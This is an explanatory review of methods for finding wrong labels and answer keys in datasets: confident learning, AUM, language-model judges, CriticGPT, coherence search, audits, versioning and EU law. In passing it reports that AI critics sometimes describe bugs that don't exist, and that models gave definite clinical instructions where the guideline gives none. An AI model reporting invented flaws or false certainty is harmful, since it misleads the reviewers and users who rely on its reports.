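Confident learning needs only the given labels and a classifier's predictions. It is the algorithm behind the Cleanlab software and the 2021 count of errors in ten test sets. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) first get a prediction for each item from a classifier that did not train on it. They split the data into four parts, train a classifier on three, apply it to the fourth, and repeat until they have predictions for all four. Otherwise, the classifier could repeat a wrong label it had memorised.

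The next step sets a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives to $j$ on the items labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i = j} \hat{p}_j(x_i)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of items labelled $j$, and $\hat{p}_j(x_i)$ is the predicted probability that item $i$ belongs to that class. An item's likely label is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, the most probable one wins. Take eight X-rays:

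| X-ray | Given label | Probability of "fracture" | Probability of "healthy" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fracture | 0.95 | 0.05 | Fracture |
| 2 | Fracture | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fracture |
| 3 | Fracture | 0.75 | 0.25 | Fracture |
| 4 | Fracture | 0.20 | 0.80 | Healthy |
| 5 | Healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 | Healthy |
| 6 | Healthy | 0.10 | 0.90 | Healthy |
| 7 | Healthy | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
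| 8 | Healthy | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fracture |

The threshold for "fracture" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.20, which is 0.70. The threshold for "healthy" is 0.60. X-ray 7 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out. A simpler rule that picks the more probable class would have flagged it. Separate thresholds also help when the classifier is overconfident about one class or when one class is much rarer than the other.

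The method then counts given labels against likely ones:

| Given label | Likely fracture | Likely healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy | 1 | 2 |

The suspects, X-rays 4 and 8, are in the off-diagonal cells. To estimate the error rate, the method scales each row up to its full number of labels. The "healthy" row has four labels but only three counted items, so its one suspect counts as 1.33. The estimate is 2.33 errors in eight labels, or 29%. The developer can then rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative. X-ray 8 comes first at −0.80, then X-ray 4 at −0.60.

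Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after changing 20% or 40% of the labels. The version described here had a precision of 67% to 78% and a recall of 84% to 91%. Results on natural errors were weaker. When people checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet's training set, 58% had some problem, but that includes pictures of several objects and classes that overlap. The count table helped find such overlaps, including 645 images labelled "projectile" that were probably missiles and a swimsuit class, "maillot", that appears twice. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not closely match the ones people recognise.

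Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error, but only under strict conditions. Every member of a class must be equally likely to be mislabelled, each label must be more likely to appear on items of its own class than on items of any other, and the predictions can't be too inaccurate.

### Other signals

Several other methods look for the same conflict between a label and what a model has learned from the other items. The area under the margin (AUM), from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, follows an item throughout training:

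$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{(t)}_{\tilde{y}} - \max_{k \neq \tilde{y}} z^{(t)}_{k}\right)$$

where $z^{(t)}_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ after pass $t$. (This margin is a gap between class scores, unlike the margin of a preference pair.) If somebody has labelled a picture of a bird "dog", the correctly labelled birds keep raising its "bird" score, and only its own label raises its "dog" score. Its AUM therefore tends to be negative.

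A correctly labelled image of a rare dog breed can also have a low AUM, so the method needs a cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues move some training images into an invented class, which the network can learn only by memorising the images. They then flag every other image whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile for the invented class. When many labels were wrong at random, precision and recall were both at least 90% in most tests.

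Data maps also follow items through training. They plot the average probability the model assigns to an item's given label against how much that probability fluctuates. Easy items have a high average, and ambiguous items have a probability that fluctuates. Wrong labels tend to be among the hard items, whose average stays low. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) adapts data maps to models built from decision trees.

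Influence estimates predict how the loss on held-out items would change if training had left out a particular item. A simple approximation compares that item's gradient with those of the held-out items. If they point in opposite directions, learning the item's label makes the model worse on the held-out items, which is a reason to check the label. Neighbour methods turn each item into a vector and compare its label with those of the nearest items. An X-ray labelled "healthy" is suspect if nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "fracture".

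A developer can also flag a label when none of several models predicts it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how well this works on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a complete human relabelling in which 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo focused on benchmark builders, who often make a test harder by keeping the images that strong models get wrong, and so collect wrong labels by accident. The table adds recall, calculated from Guo's figures as precision times the share flagged, divided by 11.1%.

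| Classifiers that must all reject the label | Images flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 41% | about 40% |
| 66 | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Requiring more models to agree raises precision but misses more errors. Most of the false alarms in the last row were correctly labelled images that also showed other objects. Ranking the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label did almost as well as requiring all 66 to fail, with 58% precision for the same number of flags.

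The relabelling also gives a rough idea of how many errors confident learning missed. For the 2021 count, workers checked the flagged images and found errors in enough of them to make up 5.8% of these same images. If the relabelling is right, confident learning caught at most about half of the errors. It probably caught fewer, since the 2021 count included some images that fit both the original label and the proposed one.

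### When the checking model has learned the error

All these methods work only if the model responds differently to right and wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) makes this point about predicted probabilities and proposes loss functions that keep the probabilities for right and wrong labels separate during training. But when an error is systematic, the model learns it as if it were correct, so this difference disappears.

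Suppose a dataset contains 100 X-rays with the same kind of faint fracture. Radiologists missed it in 90 and labelled those "healthy", while one careful reader labelled the other 10 "fracture". A classifier trained on similar X-rays will give "healthy" a probability of about 0.9 on all 100. With the thresholds from the earlier example, confident learning accepts the 90 wrong labels and flags the 10 right ones, so its precision and recall on these X-rays are both zero. Rotating the four parts of the data doesn't help, because each part contains the same error.

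The other signals fail for the same reason. The 90 wrong labels reinforce one another during training, so their AUM is high. The nearest neighbours of a faint fracture are other faint fractures labelled "healthy". If the held-out X-rays have the same errors, influence estimates will mark the careful reader's labels as harmful. More models trained on the same labels would only add votes for "healthy".

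Pleiss and colleagues measured a milder version of this. They changed some CIFAR-10 labels either at random or always to one particular wrong class, removed the images that their method flagged, and retrained:

| Labels changed | Test error without cleaning | After cleaning | Trained only on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, at random | 25.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| 40%, at random | 43.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
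| 20%, to one wrong class | 23.7% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 40%, to one wrong class | 43.7% | 41.3% | 10.8% |

In the last row, cleaning barely helped, even though 60% of the labels in every class were correct. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to score "dog" fairly high for any bird. The mislabelled birds then have only a slightly negative margin, well above that of the invented class, so few fall below the cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that such frequent and regular errors are common in practice.

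Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that natural errors can be regular enough to defeat these methods. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote some, had every page checked against them, and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The errors follow patterns, and 84% of the 3,878 pages moved out of the "letter" category were memos. Larson and Leach report that a model trained on such labels learns the faulty convention and is confident in the wrong labels, so they relied on human review instead of confident learning or AUM. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 categories, so even a good detector could not have suggested a correct label for them.

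### Language models as checkers

A language model can check references in a dataset it wasn't trained on, so it may not have learned that dataset's errors. The simplest check is to have the model solve each item, then flag any reference that differs from the model's answer.

The flags are more useful when the model is better at solving the problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong and the model solves 90% of the problems. It gives the right answer on about 45 of the 50, so it flags those keys. But it also gets about 95 of the other 950 problems wrong and flags their correct keys, so only about a third of the flags point to real errors. With two such models, the developer could flag a key only when both models give the same answer and it differs from the key. If the models' mistakes were independent, this would catch about 40 wrong keys with at most 10 false alarms. But models that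 learned from similar text often make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

Making the model write down its own answer before comparing it with the reference also helps, as Zhou found with mathematics problems. AI-assisted checking can find errors that expert reviewers miss, as it did in FrontierMath.

Guo measured the precision and recall of two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges of image labels. A label counted as flagged only if both judges called it wrong. The ground truth is the full human relabelling for the first three rows below, and the judgements of one annotator who had not seen the judges' decisions for the last two. ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A are collections of images that earlier classifiers got wrong.

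| Images | Labels really wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 68% | 47% |
| ImageNet images that pass ImageNet-Hard's screen | 49% | 90% | 72% |
| ImageNet-Hard, images taken from ImageNet | 32% | 76% | 40% |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from other sources | 41% | 84% | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | – | 7% |

The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that the annotator found in ImageNet-Hard's other sources. In ImageNet-A, they found only one of 14. A developer who had tested the judges on the fourth row and then used them on ImageNet-A would have concluded that its labels were nearly clean. Guo tried to correct for the judges' known error rates and estimated that 0% to 3% of the labels were wrong, but the annotator had found 10%.

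If classifiers narrow the search first, precision improves but recall falls sharply. ImageNet-Hard's screen keeps 3.3% of ImageNet's validation images, and these contain about 16% of the wrong labels, according to Guo's figures. The judges then catch 72% of those, so the two steps find only about 11% of all the errors.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be disagreements between people. Guo scored an older human relabelling of ImageNet against the newer one. On the random images, the older one had 36% precision and 56% recall. The judges were much more precise, with only slightly lower recall. The single annotator also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a test with known answers.

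### Models that write criticism

A critic model reads a question and its answer and describes any problems it finds. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained one at OpenAI called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where a bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

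CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks were not programming tasks, unlike the ones it was trained on. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

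Reviewers were therefore about four times as likely to make a substantial change when rechecking an answer the critic had flagged as when rechecking answers without it, though roughly three-quarters of the flags led to no substantial change. The comparison does not measure what share of all errors the critic found. The reviewers had also read the critique, so a persuasive but mistaken one could have swayed some of them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist. Longer critiques catch more real problems but also contain more false ones. Critiques that contractors wrote with the critic's help contained fewer false claims than those the critic produced alone.

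### Looking for answers that fit together

Another approach is to have the model label the whole set without the references. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes one such method, internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that do not contradict one another and lets the model predict each one from the others. A developer could then check the references that differ from these labels.

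Suppose three related questions each have drug A (outdated) or drug B (correct) as a possible answer. When the other two labels are both B, the model gives B a probability of 0.9 for the remaining question. When they are both A, it gives A a probability of 0.8. When they are mixed, it gives each drug 0.5. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a score for each set of labels:

| Labels | Score |
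|---|---|
| B, B, B | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 |
| A, A, A | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 |
| B, B, A | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03 |

The search strongly rejects the mixed set, so it would expose an isolated wrong reference. It favors one uniform set over the other much less strongly, and this preference depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data had contained more text recommending A, the search could select the outdated advice for all three questions.

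Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and report that it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model already contains much of what the labels would teach it. But *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that this method and several related ones pursue the same objective, and proves that they succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. A developer who could be sure that this condition held for a topic would have less need to search for wrong references.

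### Does cleaning improve the trained model?

Removing flagged items can make a model worse, since a detector may flag useful hard examples as errors. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, which are mostly right, one method that Pleiss and colleagues tested removed 27% of the images and raised test error from 33.0% to 38.2%. Their own method removed 13% and lowered the error to 31.8%.

For preference data, Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each version with DPO, and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model. Several methods came in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. A selection of the average scores, where higher is better:

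| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs whose labels were contradicted by a majority of the six reward models was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. With four other starting models, it raised the score in 11 of 16 cases. Flipping those labels did worse than removing the pairs on all four datasets, and worse than no cleaning on three. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and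 some of the contradicted labels were correct.

The gains are weak evidence that the method found wrong labels. Keeping only complex prompts, without checking any labels, raised the score on three of the four datasets, although the difference on HelpSteer2 was tiny. The reward model that scored the results may also favour the same kinds of responses as the six that chose the data. Yeh and Li did not use that model for cleaning, and GPT-4o's comparisons also favoured the cleaned data. But they had no verified labels, so they could not measure the method's precision or recall.

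Correcting a few references may have no visible effect. For a pilot experiment in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol review suspicious labels in three datasets of short texts marked with emotions. They changed 62 training items and retrained a classifier for each dataset. The average F1 score across emotions rose by 0.002 on one dataset and fell by 0.007 and 0.001 on the others. But the 62 items were less than 0.1% of the training data, and the test labels were not changed, so the experiment could hardly have shown a large benefit.

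Correcting labels thoroughly can help a good deal. Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on RVL-CDIP after people had corrected its labels, then tested them on about 1,000 documents from other sources. Average accuracy per category rose for every model, by 1.6 to 9.6 points. Because people made the corrections, the result shows what cleaning can achieve if it finds the systematic errors, but not how well an automatic detector would have done.

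### Mistakes that the checker and the model share

A language model that learned from the withdrawn guideline will approve drug A as the reference. If the developer then trains a model from the same family, that model probably starts with the same error, and training on the approved reference strengthens it. A checker from another company helps only to the extent that it learned from different sources. Zhou's panel of judges from three model families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

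A checker can also create systematic errors. Different annotators' mistakes partly cancel out in training, but if one model rewrites every reference that differs from its own answer, the same mistakes can recur throughout the set. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse.

Developers sometimes estimate a checker's recall by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. This overestimates recall if the planted errors are random slips and the natural ones are shared misconceptions. Suppose a dataset has 60 wrong references, of which 40 are slips and 20 follow the old guideline. A checker that catches 90% of the slips and 5% of the outdated answers finds 37 of the 60, a recall of 62%, but a test with planted slips would have suggested 90%. Correcting those 37 cuts the error rate by more than half,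 but 19 of the 23 remaining errors are outdated answers, the kind that a model learns most easily. To find those 19, the checker needs evidence it did not learn in training, such as the text of the current guideline.

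## Auditing and maintaining a reference set

An audit checks references against evidence from outside the dataset. For the drug question, a reviewer would open the current guideline and see that it recommends drug B. Developers can rarely check every item, so they check only some. The audit's value depends on how they choose those items and what the reviewers see before they decide.

### Answering before seeing the reference

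Suppose a developer asks experts to check 400 of 10,000 medical references, drawn at random. The experts should answer each question before they see its reference, because a reviewer who sees the reference first may go along with it. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models choose what a given character would choose, describes such a check. Three experts answered 176 of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the key. All three picked the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then approved all 19 keys, but that expert knew which option was the key, so the approval is weaker evidence than the first three experts' answers.

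Before seeing the answer key, reviewers should also list every answer they could defend, as in the instructions for *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026). These lists help distinguish wrong references from questions with several right answers. Reviewers also need clear definitions. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, adjudicators corrected roughly a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, because the original reviewers had disagreed about what counted as data sharing.

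Each answer also needs a record of the passage that supports it, the edition the passage comes from and the date the expert read it. Without that record, a doctor who remembers the withdrawn guideline could approve drug A.

When an expert's answer conflicts with the reference, another expert decides between them. This adjudicator should see the candidate answers in random order, without knowing which is the reference or whether a person or a model wrote each one. The developer should keep the original answers and the reasons for each ruling. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) follows much of this procedure for tests of customer-service agents. Its annotators saw neither the reference nor any automatic verdict. They disagreed on 62 conversations, settled these in a meeting, and wrote a justification for every ruling.

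Many dataset builders take shortcuts at this stage. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a multilingual benchmark with two annotators per item. When the annotators disagreed and no third review took place, the first annotator's label became the reference label 98.7% of the time. Users can't tell these labels from labels both annotators agreed on. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two annotators disagreed on 165 of 1,700 labels for clinical notes, and the senior neurologist who settled the conflicts was one of the two. The neurologist kept their own label in 93 cases and switched to the other annotator's in 72.

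Another shortcut is to review only the human labels that disagree with a model, so every correction brings the references closer to the model's labels. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports a score of 0.950 for an automatic classifier after such a review. The score fell to 0.900 when a third person, who could not see the earlier labels, settled all the disagreements.

### What a random sample can show

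If the reviewers find 24 wrong references among the 400, the estimated error rate $\hat r$ is 6%. The usual 95% range for a sample of $n$ items is

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

which here gives 6% plus or minus 2.3 points, or 3.7% to 8.3%. The size of the full dataset hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

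The formula fails when the reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The developer can instead ask how high the true rate $r$ could be and still leave a 5% chance of drawing no errors. For 100 items,

$$(1-r)^{100} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 3\%$$

When a check of $n$ items finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. None of the 176 questions in HEART-Bench needed a new key, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%.

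These ranges account only for sampling error, not reviewers' mistakes. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, drew 200 random examples from BIRD's development set of database questions. Two doctoral students reviewed each example separately, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found errors in 68 examples, or 34%, with a margin of error of 6.6 points. Jin and colleagues had earlier corrected 48 of 100 random examples from the same set. Chance alone would seldom produce a 14-point gap, so the two teams probably differed in what they counted as an error or in how thoroughly they checked.

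A random sample can also miss a small group of related errors. If one outdated guideline affects 50 of the 10,000 references, a sample of 400 contains two of them on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. The developer can check more items from suspect groups, as long as the final estimate corrects for this. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) gives the standard method, which weights each checked item by the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group. In this invented example, the suspect group is references from guidelines more than five years old:

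| Group | References | Checked | Wrong | Weight per item | Estimated wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older guidelines | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All others | 9,000 | 300 | 9 | 30 | 270 |

The estimate is 470 wrong references in 10,000, or 4.7%. Without the weights, 29 errors in 400 items would suggest 7.3%.

### Why a targeted search is also needed

A random sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. At a 6% rate, the full set has about 600 wrong references, and the reviewers have found 24. To find many more, they have to look where errors are likely.

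Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, audited a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long documents. Zhang reviewed questions where one system had given a confident answer that was marked wrong, and corrected 106 entries. Each correction includes the original entry, and all but 13 include the page or arithmetic that supports the change. One question asks how much Amazon's allowance for returned goods changed from 2016 to 2017. The reference answer was 60.3%, but the allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the correct answer is −60.3%. In 38 cases Zhang changed the question, for example by stating which of a company's debts to include in "total debt".

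Zhang writes that the error rate for the whole benchmark "remains unmeasured", because the 106 corrections came from a search that covered only questions on which the system and the reference disagreed. If both had the same wrong answer, the question never came up for review.

A developer can combine the two approaches by checking every item that a model flags and a random sample of the rest. Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026) did this in *TalkTag* for a model that marks grammatical errors in transcripts of children's speech. They reviewed all 854 sentences the model had marked and a random sample of 2,200 from the roughly 12,700 it had left unmarked. The sample contained 7 probable misses, which suggests about 40 among all the unmarked sentences.

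A random sample can also correct the count from an automatic checker. Zhou and colleagues' system flagged 42.8% of BIRD's development set. On the random sample, it had flagged 91% of the wrong references (the true-positive rate, TPR) and 11% of the sound ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). The true error rate is then

$$r = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

or about 39%, with a range of 33% to 45%. This range is about as wide as the one from the 200 hand-checked examples alone. The automatic search added little to the estimate of the rate, but it gave the team a list of suspects to check.

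For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewers checked the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that all 21 models got right. Checking the second group could reveal mistakes that the models share with the reference, though 20 questions is a small sample.

### What reviewers find when a model and a reference disagree

When a model disagrees with a reference annotation, the reference often isn't wrong. Venturini and colleagues compared their model with human annotations on 687 test sentences and found 44 disagreements. A reviewer saw both versions without knowing which was the reference, and could mark each as correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. Both versions were acceptable in 20 cases, and the model's was better in 5. Replacing all 44 references with the model's versions would have improved those 5 but could have made as many as 19 others worse.

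Sometimes the error is in the program that compares a model's answer with the reference. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems, into Omni-MATH-2. They then had two automatic judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark GPT-5's answers against the references. The judges disagreed on 338 answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases the dataset was at fault, including 11 with a wrong or incomplete reference. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it failed to determine whether two expressions were equal.

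One of the incomplete references is for a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers all the solutions. GPT-5 mini marked the formula wrong because its instructions required it to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for a mistaken reason.

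A developer should rule out a marking error before asking an expert to judge the reference. Ballon and colleagues found 11 faulty references, but this count can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole set, because they examined only answers on which the judges disagreed and did not systematically revise the reference answers.

### Dates and expiry

A reference that passes an audit can become wrong later. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, includes safeguards against this. Each answer has a link to its source, the date Epstein read the source, the exact sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program regularly reopens each source and checks that the sentence is still there.

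One answer in the key was out of date before any model was tested. The question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein's answer came from a 2017 review article, which gave at least 10 years or until age 21, but the national guideline had reduced the 10-year minimum to 5 years in 2020. Of 28 models, 19 were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and 8 were marked right for giving the old one.

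A journal article doesn't change when a later guideline overrules it, so a program that only looks for changes to the article will miss the problem. A better check is whether the responsible body has issued anything newer on the subject. If each reference includes its guideline and edition, a developer can find every affected item as soon as a new edition appears. Developers should review expired items rather than delete them automatically, since most expired advice is still right.

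Some questions need "uncertain" as an answer. AusClinBench has five vaccination questions on which the guideline gives no instruction, so the correct reply is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Models gave an instruction anyway in 82% of their answers. A training set that forces a definite answer to such questions teaches models to do the same. A developer should use a separate label for references that nobody has managed to verify, because those may have a definite answer. Zhang, for example, couldn't prove that about 95 disputed entries were wrong, and so documented them but left them unchanged.

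### Corrections and versions

Outsiders can help find errors if they have somewhere to report them. Scale AI ran a bounty for significant errors in Humanity's Last Exam until March 2025. A bounty can leave many errors behind, because people report only the ones they happen to notice. When Zhai and colleagues later revised the exam, about a quarter of its questions still appeared to have a defect that could affect grading. A maintainer's own review can also miss many errors. BIRD's makers released a corrected development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' random sample remained unchanged.

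Correcting a reference set makes old and new scores hard to compare, so maintainers should publish the corrected set as a new version and keep the old one available, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of models that operate computers, forbids editing a published release and allows score comparisons only within one release. *RealVuln* (2026), a test of tools that find security flaws, identifies each release by a code computed from its contents, including the reference labels. Changing a single label changes the code, so nobody can alter the labels unnoticed.

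Correcting a test takes little work if its makers have kept the models' answers. Epstein rescored the stored answers to the rheumatic fever question without running any model again, and every model's score moved by 0.7 points. Rescoring can't fix a model trained on a wrong reference, because the error has already changed the model's parameters. To correct such a model, the developer first needs a record of which models trained on which version of the data.

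If there are only a few scattered errors, correcting the data for the next training run is probably enough. If the error covers a whole topic, the developer should test the current model on that topic against the new standard. A model that has learned the old advice may need further training on corrected answers, or retraining from a copy saved before it saw the wrong ones. Further training takes less compute, but in the experiments on bad advice and insecure code it sometimes left part of the damage. Until the repair works, the developer can stop offering the model for that topic.

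### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. It also requires developers' data management to cover labelling, cleaning and updating, among other steps.

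Developers don't have to comply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying them are now in force. DLA Piper, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law.

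Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require random samples or blind review. Because it refers to the system's intended purpose, a developer whose system advises today's patients would have a weaker case for arguing that labels copied accurately from an official guideline are still free of errors after the guideline is withdrawn. General-purpose language models have their own chapter in the Act, so Article 10 matters for a chatbot mainly when somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

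Epstein proposes that Australian regulators set a minimum standard on local rules for any model in a clinical product. Independent clinicians would need to review the answer keys, and a body would need to keep the test questions secret and retest models as the rules change. Epstein's own answer keys have not yet had an independent review.

### Cost, and experts whom models outperform

Expert time is the main expense in an audit. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 400 references, the audit takes about 270 hours, not counting time spent settling disagreements. Automatic checks cost far less. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running four models over BIRD's 1,534 development examples costs about $51. But the corrections their system proposed fixed only 44% of the wrong database queries, which left people to repair the rest.

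How much checking is worthwhile depends on how a developer trains on the references. Reinforcement learning may reuse a few hundred problems many times. Checking all 800 problems in a set like the one Yang and colleagues used would take only twice as long as the 400-item audit. With a fine-tuning set of a million examples, a developer can realistically only check a sample and run a targeted search.

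The harder problem is finding someone qualified to judge a reference answer when models outperform the available experts. An expert can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found alone. For example, to decide whether two formulas in Omni-MATH-2 were equal, Ballon and colleagues' mathematicians worked through the proof with help from five language models. In such cases the adjudicator judges the evidence and doesn't have to know the subject better than the model.

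Agreement among models can't replace that evidence. On one billing question in AusClinBench, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. On the rheumatic fever question, most models were right and the answer key was wrong. In both cases, only the current official text could show which answer was correct.

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. Epoch AI has a set of 68 problems written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. No expert has to judge the solution, but someone must confirm that each Lean statement matches the original problem. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI warns that errors may remain and is seeking further expert review.

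Developers may also let AI agents update the references, as *DeepFact* (2026) does for a benchmark on the accuracy of research reports. It mixes in hidden items with known answers to detect whether the agents become less accurate, and has people recheck the set once the agents have changed about 5% of the verdicts. Like planted errors, the hidden items are a fair test only if they include mistakes that models commonly share.

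When no proof, official text or measurement can settle whether an answer is correct, a developer can keep the item out of training until better evidence appears.
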